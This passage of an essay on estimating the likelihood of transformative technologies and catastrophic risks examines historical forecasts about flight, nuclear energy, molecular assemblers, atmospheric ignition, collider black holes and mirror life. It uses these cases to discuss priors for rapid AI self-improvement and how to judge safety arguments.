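There are still reasons to prefer some reference classes over others. A class should include failures as well as successes. Davidson's list of 11 ambitious technologies had a median completion time of 75 years, but all of them had succeeded, so he lowered his estimate to allow for forgotten failures. A class can also go out of date. The figure for conjectures is based on how fast human mathematicians resolved them, and it may be too low now that AI systems help to prove them.

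Davidson suggests testing a prior on other cases. In 2020 scientists were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that might transform the world. If a rule for setting the prior seems reasonable for AGI but implies that several of the ten will arrive within a decade, it is too generous. Likewise, a sceptic's rule is too strict if it would have made every past transformation practically impossible.

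The reference class should also match the claim. A prior based on how often processes have grown a thousandfold without slowing suits the claim Thorstad disputes, but it is far too low for the claim that AI will make AI research five times faster. People who defend the weaker claim should not have to meet the burden of proof for the stronger one, nor should they describe their claim as dramatically as the stronger one.

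Different classes also lead to different testable predictions. If AI research is like drug discovery, each gain will take more effort than the last, and METR's doubling of the pace should level off unless spending keeps rising. If it is like the accelerating example, the intervals between equal gains should keep shrinking even when the number of chips grows slowly. We would learn more from a few more years of such measurements, published with the research effort behind the gains, than from another argument about which class is the natural one.

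A government may have to choose before then. Suppose, as in the forecaster's example, that rapid self-improvement would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A prior of 1 in 1,000 puts the probability of disaster at 0.01%, far too low to justify the precaution that breaks even at 0.2%. A prior of 4% puts it at 0.4%, which is enough. Thorstad adds that if the danger is distant, safety measures designed for today's systems may not work on the later, dangerous ones. A precaution would then prevent a smaller fraction of the loss, so a government that accepts the 4% prior could still have good reason to wait.

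## What forecasts about flight, nuclear energy and molecular machines show

People who argue about priors for AI often cite eminent scientists who dismissed flying machines and nuclear power shortly before somebody built them. These stories tend to leave out exactly what the scientists claimed and what evidence they had. Both matter in judging whether a careful person at the time should have agreed with them. The same questions apply to molecular assemblers, which would build things molecule by molecule but do not exist yet.

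### Newcomb's scaling argument

In September 1901 and October 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb published magazine articles that were pessimistic about flying machines. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903.

In his most famous sentence, which appears in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb claims that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces can make a practicable machine for flying people long distances, and that this has been demonstrated as completely as anything in physics. He explains in the preface that the chapter containing it combines the two articles. The sentence is not in the 1901 article, so he either published it in the other article, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, or added it for the book, more than two years after their flight.

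Newcomb's main argument was that flying machines become harder to keep in the air as they get larger. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area, so each square foot of wing has to support twice the weight. A watchmaker might make a machine that could carry a button around a room, but Newcomb thought larger copies would become too heavy to fly before they could lift a man.

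The law is true, but it does not set a size at which flight becomes impossible, and Newcomb never calculated one. The weight a wing can support grows with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine can still fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. It then needs more power per pound of its weight. How much power an engine could deliver per pound was an engineering question, and engineers were making engines lighter. Newcomb himself accepted that a wing can carry any weight if it moves fast enough, and he accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that an inventor could get round the law by changing the design instead of enlarging it.

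He imagined a pilot flying at several hundred feet per second who could not slow down without falling. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Success at Kitty Hawk*, the Wrights' machine weighed 750 pounds with its pilot, had a 12-horsepower engine and flew at an airspeed of 34 miles per hour, or about 50 feet per second. The last flight of the day covered over 850 feet in 59 seconds.

Newcomb also argued from past failures. He wrote that people had almost never solved a problem their predecessors had failed to solve without discovering something those predecessors could not have conceived of. He compared flight to squaring the circle, although flight, unlike squaring the circle, had not been proved impossible.

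In his 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb rightly called "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" an unsound inference. He also predicted there that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Yet in 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile. Other inventors had flown in gliders, which showed that machines big enough to carry a person could stay up for a while. Such a machine still needed an engine and a way to steer.

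The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift that published data had led them to expect. According to Brewminate's *Learning to Fly*, Wilbur said at the end of that year that people would not fly in the brothers' lifetimes. The brothers then questioned the data. They built a small wind tunnel and tested 38 wing surfaces in it, as the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* describes, and found that the published figures were wrong.

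A careful observer in 1903 should have thought powered flight possible and fairly likely within a couple of decades. Newcomb had some reason to doubt that it was close, since Langley's full-sized machine had just failed. But he was wrong to present a guess about engineering as if it followed from physical law.

Even after the Wrights succeeded, people reasoned badly from missing evidence. By late 1905 Wilbur had flown 24 miles near Dayton, Ohio. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted the brothers' claims, partly because it assumed reporters would have found out about flights like that. But few reporters had gone to the field to look.

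### What Rutherford called moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". His exact words are uncertain. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version that applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The version from *The Times*, reproduced by Today in Science History, lacks that qualification, as does *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* on the meeting, signed A. F. Rutherford may have meant only the methods of 1933, but two days after the talk the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) told readers in New Zealand, under the words "A theory exploded", that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

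Rutherford had good evidence about those methods. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, a method that has never produced useful power. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as the reactions released.

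He also had a weaker argument. Badash and colleagues quote him reassuring a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This argument from missing evidence assumes that people would know if it had happened. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained nuclear chain reactions about two billion years ago. Engineers can also build arrangements of matter that do not occur in nature, such as steam engines.

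Many of Rutherford's colleagues shared his doubts. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using nuclear energy seemed. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave a more useful answer in 1934. He thought charged particles such as protons would not work, but that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more of them, "one is all set".

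A careful observer in 1933 should have agreed with Rutherford about protons and kept an open mind about neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. Landau's answer was better than a flat denial because it named the discovery that would change his mind. By 1936 Rutherford was also saying publicly that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them with little energy.

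Rutherford may also have acted on a possibility he thought unlikely. In about 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might someday matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether this was idle chatter, but Hankey took it seriously. Mentioning it to Hankey took almost no effort, so Rutherford could have found it worthwhile without thinking a weapon likely.

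### Szilard's unfinished search

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, read about Rutherford's talk in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), a transcript of tapes from about 1960, he recalls realizing as he crossed a street that if some element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. The BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told this story twice, with slightly different details.

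If each split causes k more on average, one split leads to kⁿ splits after n generations. When k is 2, 80 generations give about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. When k is 0.9, the reaction dies out. Rutherford's arithmetic did not apply to such a process, because the material itself would supply the neutrons and nobody would have to fire billions of particles at it.

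Szilard did not know of an element that would do this. He first suspected beryllium, because its mass seemed large enough for it to break apart, but the published mass of helium was wrong and beryllium was stable. He then planned to have all 92 elements tested and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, which Weizmann tried but failed to raise. Szilard later studied indium, without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the chain reaction, because he could not make it work.

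That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium they had bombarded with neutrons contained barium, a much lighter element. The uranium nuclei had split, a process physicists soon called fission.

Szilard's failures had been weak evidence against a chain reaction, because he had examined only a few of the 92 elements. He could not afford the full search, which would have included uranium. Researchers in Rome, Berlin and Paris had been bombarding uranium for years, but they mistook some of the products for new elements heavier than uranium. Their experiments had been producing fission without anyone recognising it, so its absence from the physics journals was little evidence that it could not happen.

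### Fermi's ten per cent

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he reasoned that the fragments should give off neutrons. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi, who had also thought of a chain reaction, that any such result should be kept from Germany. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". This is Szilard's account from about twenty years later, so the words may not be exact.

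Fermi had reasons for doubt. A chain reaction required fission to release neutrons, and enough of those neutrons had to cause further fissions. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 report on the atomic bomb project, lists how a reaction can lose neutrons. Some escape from the material, and uranium or impurities absorb others without fission. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. If the losses were large enough, k would be below 1.

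Rabi's point was about what to do given the 10% estimate, which he did not dispute. Szilard described his disagreement with Fermi in the same terms. He said they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi's caution suits deciding what to believe, while Szilard's suits choosing what to do when one mistake would be far worse than the other. In the earlier example, the cheaper precaution breaks even at a probability of 0.2%, and 10% is fifty times that.

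They could also find out more at very little cost. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Radium inside beryllium gives off slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons from a nearby piece of uranium must come from fission. He and Walter Zinn saw them in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Szilard had first asked wealthier friends for the money, but they wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work, and he could not be sure without doing it.

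Szilard and Fermi next disagreed about whether secrecy would help. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back their papers, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues then published the same discovery. Fermi now thought silence made no sense, while Szilard thought Joliot would have to do the same if the Americans kept quiet. They were disagreeing about what fraction of the harm secrecy would prevent, which is r in the earlier formula. The French paper had made r much smaller, whatever the chance of a bomb. The head of the department decided in favour of publishing.

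On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's team ran the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction. This does not show that ten per cent was a bad estimate, since events that a good forecaster gives a ten per cent chance still happen about one time in ten. The estimate may have been too low, given Szilard's argument that the fragments had excess neutrons, but a single outcome cannot show whether it was.

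Writers on AI risk still repeat the exchange between Rabi and Fermi, as in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The exchange is a good reply to anyone who gives AI a ten per cent chance of killing everybody and then ignores the risk, but deciding whether the chance is ten per cent requires evidence about AI.

### Drexler and Smalley

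In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines called assemblers, which would build objects with atomic precision, including more assemblers. He thought they could transform medicine and industry but also threaten life on Earth. Like Deutsch, he started from what the laws of physics allow. Ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build proteins by joining smaller molecules in a specified order, and Drexler's later calculations suggested that artificial machines could do more.

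Ribosomes support Drexler's proposal in much the same way that birds supported the case for flying machines. Both show that something similar is physically possible, but not that engineers can achieve it with different materials. Newcomb made this point about birds, and it was fair, though he concluded too much from it.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). He argued that a machine would need to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

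In *Nanotechnology*, Baum (2003) introduces the two men's debate about this in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, with their atoms still bonded to their neighbours. If so, Smalley had shown the impossibility of a machine that Drexler had not proposed.

Smalley's next objection was better. Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes, but the enzymes we know work in water, where they cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his machines would use no enzymes and would control reactions by position alone. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce some reaction, but usually not the desired one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably. It was fair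 to ask for such an argument, because Drexler was claiming that the machines could make a huge variety of things.

Both men also treated the other side's lack of proof as evidence for their own view. Smalley wrote that Drexler's "failure to provide a working strategy" showed that he implicitly agreed the idea could not work. But Drexler plainly did not agree, and something can be possible even if its proponent can't explain how to build it. Drexler wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", and that Smalley's reliance on a straw man might lead people to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism. In a 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he added that no scientist he had heard of would endorse Smalley's argument about water.

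The lack of a refutation supports Drexler only to the extent that qualified chemists had tried to find one. In the same exchange he called an independent scientific review "long-overdue", which suggests that the scrutiny had been less thorough than he implied.

*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's report on the US nanotechnology programme, found that self-assembling molecules were already useful for making materials and simple devices. Complex products were harder to make because errors accumulate. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going in wrong, a product with 10,000 parts comes out perfect about 99% of the time, but one with ten million parts does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. A factory would therefore need ways to correct errors, as cells do.

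The committee also described experiments that moved single atoms. In 2004, a group in Australia placed individual phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. It calculated that industry would reach that scale in about 40 years if the smallest features it could make kept halving in size every five years. But the committee saw a wide gap between slow laboratory experiments and cheap manufacturing.

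The committee neither endorsed Drexler's proposal nor ruled it out. It concluded that people could calculate the speed, error rates and efficiency of such machines in theory but could not yet predict reliably what the machines would achieve, and it recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. This was close to what a careful observer should have believed, because some positional chemistry clearly worked, but a general-purpose assembler was still a conjecture and any date given for one was a guess.

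Nobody has built the assembler that Drexler described. Chemists have made much better molecular machines, work that won three of them the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and biochemists can now design new proteins with computers. The lack of an assembler is strong evidence against predictions of one by 2020, but weaker evidence against the idea itself, because few people have worked directly on it. Drexler blamed slow progress on the belief that assemblers were infeasible. If that belief discouraged researchers, their lack of success is weaker evidence that assemblers can't be built.

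### Nordmann and Roache on speculative ethics

Molecular assemblers raised ethical questions before anybody knew whether they would work. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to how some ethicists discussed such technologies. He said they begin with an "if" that describes something that might become possible, and continue with a "then" about consequences that demand attention now. In doing so, they treat a merely possible technology as one that people must prepare for. Nordmann thought this wastes scarce ethical concern on imagined futures when present technologies need it.

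This describes the planning argument well. That argument also leaves out how probable the "if" is, which has the same effect as setting the probability to 100%.

Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought ethicists should look for the work that does most to promote what is valuable, which is not always work on current problems or the most likely future ones. In her view, an unlikely problem may deserve attention if the stakes are high enough.

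Roache is right that improbability alone does not settle where attention should go, but her reply does not refute Nordmann's complaint. Preparing for a speculative danger takes people's time, among other resources, and whether the danger justifies this depends partly on its probability, which Nordmann accuses ethicists of forgetting. Szilard's patent is a good example of acting on a speculative danger while still treating it as uncertain. He had the patent kept secret in the 1930s because he was convinced that *if* a chain reaction could work, people could use it to make violent explosions. He did not have to assume that it would work, because secrecy required very little sacrifice from him.

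### The denials people remember

Newcomb's and Rutherford's forecasts are famous because they turned out to be wrong. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* was already quoting Newcomb's "demonstration" as a mistake in 1911, five years after the magazine had published its own doubts about the Wrights. Correct forecasts that a machine will never work seldom become famous, because nothing happens to remind people of them.

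Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts make 1,000 confident denials and that 900 are right. If people remember 30% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones, they remember 30 wrong denials and 9 right ones. About 77% of the denials they remember were wrong, compared with 10% of all the denials.

Newcomb's 1901 article correctly sided with scientists who had called a rainmaking scheme absurd. The US Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky, and enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists for objecting. Nobody now cites the case to show how well experts judge what is impossible. In the same article, Newcomb speculates that if physicists discovered the cause of gravity, people might build ships that travel as fast as the planets. His mistaken doubt about flight is much better remembered than this failed hope.

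Optimistic predictions about nuclear energy were wrong too. Badash and colleagues quote a chemist who wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and a newspaper that greeted the splitting of lithium in 1932 as the possible end of "irksome manual labour". These writers knew that atoms contain a great deal of energy but misjudged what people would soon do with it. Someone who remembers only Rutherford's "moonshine" remark might conclude that the optimists were right.

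Drexler ended his first letter by quoting Smalley's own remark that when scientists call something possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, but when they call it impossible, they are probably wrong. This was a good debating point, but famous mistaken denials cannot show how often such denials are wrong. Measuring that would require collecting denials before their outcomes were known, including unremarkable ones.

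### Studies of forecast accuracy

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues did something like this for predictions that a technology *will* arrive. They graded published forecasts and compared nine of their features, including method, subject and time horizon. Only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Near-term forecasts did better than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were about as likely to put an event too late as too early, so the study gives no simple reason to shift every predicted date earlier or later.

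Long-range forecasts can be accurate in some fields. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, asked experts to grade forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and those about collecting and processing information did much better than those about physical effects such as new weapons. But military forecasts are easier to get right because the armed forces that read them help decide which technologies get built and can fund the ones predicted.

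Forecasts of human-level AI have a worse record. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of its arrival. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so the study could not measure how accurate those predictions were. It also does not cover forecasts based on later measurements of AI research.

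None of the three studies tests Smalley's rule, because they grade predictions that something will happen, and people who say that something is impossible seldom give a date by which anyone could check. The first two also include only forecasts precise enough to grade, so a claim such as "AI will transform research" would be hard to include. Precise forecasters may be better than vague ones.

These results suggest that, for rapid self-improvement, short-range forecasts based on measured trends are more reliable than dates chosen by expert judgment. A forecaster can extend METR's measurements by a year and soon check the result. The same trend is a much poorer guide to 2040, and this method would not have helped in 1938, when there was no trend in chain reactions to extend.

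## Ruling out a disaster in advance: nuclear ignition, particle colliders and mirror life

Forecasters need earlier observations to extend a trend, and nobody can collect observations of an experiment destroying the world. To rule out such a disaster in advance, people need positive evidence that it cannot happen. Physicists have produced such evidence for nuclear bombs and particle colliders. Biologists have looked for it for mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has made yet, and have not found it.

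### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might be hot enough to start runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, head of the project's theoretical division. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

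Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in a 1946 report. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until more nuclei react. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region must gain energy faster than it loses it. The nuclei pass much of their energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is so transparent. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the bomb makes the air.

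Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that nuclei react whenever they touch, that each reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic of the likely ones, and that all of this energy stays where it is released. They also considered hydrogen, in case a bomb raised clouds of steam over the sea. The energy losses were still larger than the gains.

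They called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Even if a much larger bomb did, they expected a further loss of energy to stop the reaction.

A safety factor of 1.6 would be alarming as a best estimate, but the physicists calculated it from worst-case assumptions. If nitrogen nuclei reacted a tenth as often as assumed, the safety factor would be 16. The method works even when an important quantity is unknown, as long as the true value is no worse than the assumed one, but it doesn't account for reactions that nobody thought of.

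Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they mentioned a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work on the subject because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive fallout.

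The report came a year after the first nuclear test, so those who carried out the test had relied on earlier calculations. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash much longer and brighter than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. He knew physicists had dismissed the idea, but they could have made a mistake.

### Black holes and old stars

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. In some theories with extra spatial dimensions, these collisions could create microscopic black holes. Before the collider started, critics feared that such a black hole might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

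Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this fear with several arguments, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) summarise in *Probing the Improbable*. The first is that several physical theories imply such small black holes would vanish almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, and some physicists hoped to use the collider to test whether it exists, so critics could fairly ask for an argument that did not assume it does.

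Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and many of these particles have far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions made anything that destroys planets, it should have destroyed some by now.

This simple version has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving fast and may fly straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that black holes that pass easily through matter would be harmless.

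Giddings and Mangano closed the gap. An electrically charged black hole would slow down in ordinary matter, so the Earth would already have trapped any made by cosmic rays. Because the Earth has survived, black holes made in a collider could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their charge. Current physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate would also be unable to lose its charge.

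In case that was wrong too, Giddings and Mangano considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. They calculated how quickly a trapped black hole would grow under different theories. In some, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, while in the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars long before the stars reached the ages astronomers observe. The two physicists concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

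The old stars are strong evidence because dangerous black holes would almost certainly have caused a visible shortage of them. They also avoid most of a problem that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same even if most planets had been destroyed. But astronomers would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

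An argument from nature covers only the energies that somebody has checked. When physicists proposed a collider several times as powerful, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for it, again using dense stars, in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*.

The theoretical argument and the argument from old stars provide stronger assurance together than either does alone, because both would have to fail before anyone was in danger. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But if both also depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

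These two arguments are largely independent, because a mistake about Hawking radiation would not change the ages of stars. They are not fully independent, because the same two physicists made both and used current theories of gravity throughout. A further calculation based on Hawking radiation would have added much less assurance than the evidence from stars did.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

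Physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in spoken remarks, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The article objects that the chance of such a low estimate being wrong is much higher than the chance of disaster it gives.

Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can estimate only the probability of X given A, whereas the public wants to know the probability of X:

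P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Out of a billion cases like this one, the argument is flawed in a million, and a thousand of those end in disaster. Only about one of the other 999 million cases, where the argument is sound, ends in disaster.

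Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can enter through the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory of his time did not include radioactive heating.

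Safety arguments for colliders have had flaws too. An earlier collider in New York State ran for five years relying on a report that overlooked the problem with using planets' survival as evidence. A key analysis behind the report put the risk at no more than two in a billion per year. But the analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall.

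### Objections to the formula

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so critics have to dispute how people use it. One objection is that doubt about an argument should not always raise the estimated risk, since a mistake could have made the estimate too high or too low. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true figure can't be much lower and could be much higher.

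Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Pascal could have given his mugger the same reply. It does not work for colliders, because critics had described how running the experiment could cause harm, and nobody had described how cancelling it could.

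The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the right figure is the report's one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

The probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed poses a more serious difficulty, and Ord and colleagues admit it is the hardest quantity to estimate. They calculate that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, with 6.5 billion lives at stake. They consider it overly bold to assume a probability that low without a substantive argument, and so place a burden of proof on anyone who does.

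That burden seems too heavy. A flaw in a safety argument only removes a reason for thinking that the disaster won't happen, so people should return to what they would have believed without the argument. Most errors in a paper about black holes would leave the Earth as safe as before. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the earlier collider argument, for example, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. If someone's estimate without the argument was already one in a billion, the formula leaves it there. Independent evidence, such as the old stars, also keeps the estimated risk low when the first argument fails.

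Ord and colleagues are still right that nobody should repeat a figure such as 10⁻⁴⁰ as if it were the probability of disaster. Their formula also depends on how often arguments like this one fail and how likely a disaster would be if this one did, and safety reports seldom address either question.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Chemists can make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror organism. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

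In December 2024, 38 researchers, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned of the dangers in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They argue that immune systems, viruses and predators recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants that could hardly resist them, and spread with few natural enemies. They write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

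Adamala and colleagues do more than point out that safety is unproven, though those words sound like the planning argument. They describe a mechanism for the harm and cite experiments on parts of it, such as the finding that mirror proteins do not reliably cause the body to produce antibodies. They also compare the danger with what people would give up by not making mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may make useful medicines, but chemists can produce them without the bacteria.

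They propose that nobody create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is a prudential burden, close to the strong form of the precautionary principle but limited to one kind of organism. In 2025, nearly 100 people signed a similar statement asking for research that "convincingly demonstrates" the absence of severe risks, as quoted by Think Global Health.

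*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article for *MIT Technology Review*, describes how researchers presented experts with their own hypothesis, that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence, and asked them to refute it. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps by which the body detects an invader.

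Specialists found no immune defence that the group had overlooked. This is some evidence of danger, since they could have noticed one, but they had no way to observe whether a mirror bacterium would die harmlessly in a field.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who was among the first to investigate the danger of mirror life, says that no one has seriously challenged the hypothesis. That supports his view if he means that good attempts to refute it have failed, but hardly does if he means that few people have seriously tried.

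In a reply in *Nature*, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms but calls limits on basic research premature (Zhu, 2025). His group needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein, and no one can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. He proposes treating the first ordinary cell built this way as a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to act.

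Zhu's evidence is about when mirror life might arrive, so it does little to show that mirror life would be safe. His checkpoint also gives warning only if researchers have to pass it. Adamala and colleagues describe another possible route, in which scientists convert an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one step by step. Zhu answers that there is too little evidence this would work. If he is wrong, scientists might create mirror life without passing his checkpoint.

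Official reviews have stressed how little is known. At a 2025 workshop, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking, and another called for a research agenda to narrow disagreement among experts. A committee went further in the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), calling the concerns hypothetical and the main issue "uncertainty rather than demonstrated hazard". It recommended cautious, staged research and rules that adapt to new findings.

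The committee's description is accurate, but the lack of a demonstrated hazard is not reassuring, because nobody can demonstrate the hazard of an organism that does not exist. The committee's better reason for doubt is that mirror bacteria could not digest most natural nutrients. Adamala and colleagues reply that many common bacteria can live on nutrients without handedness.

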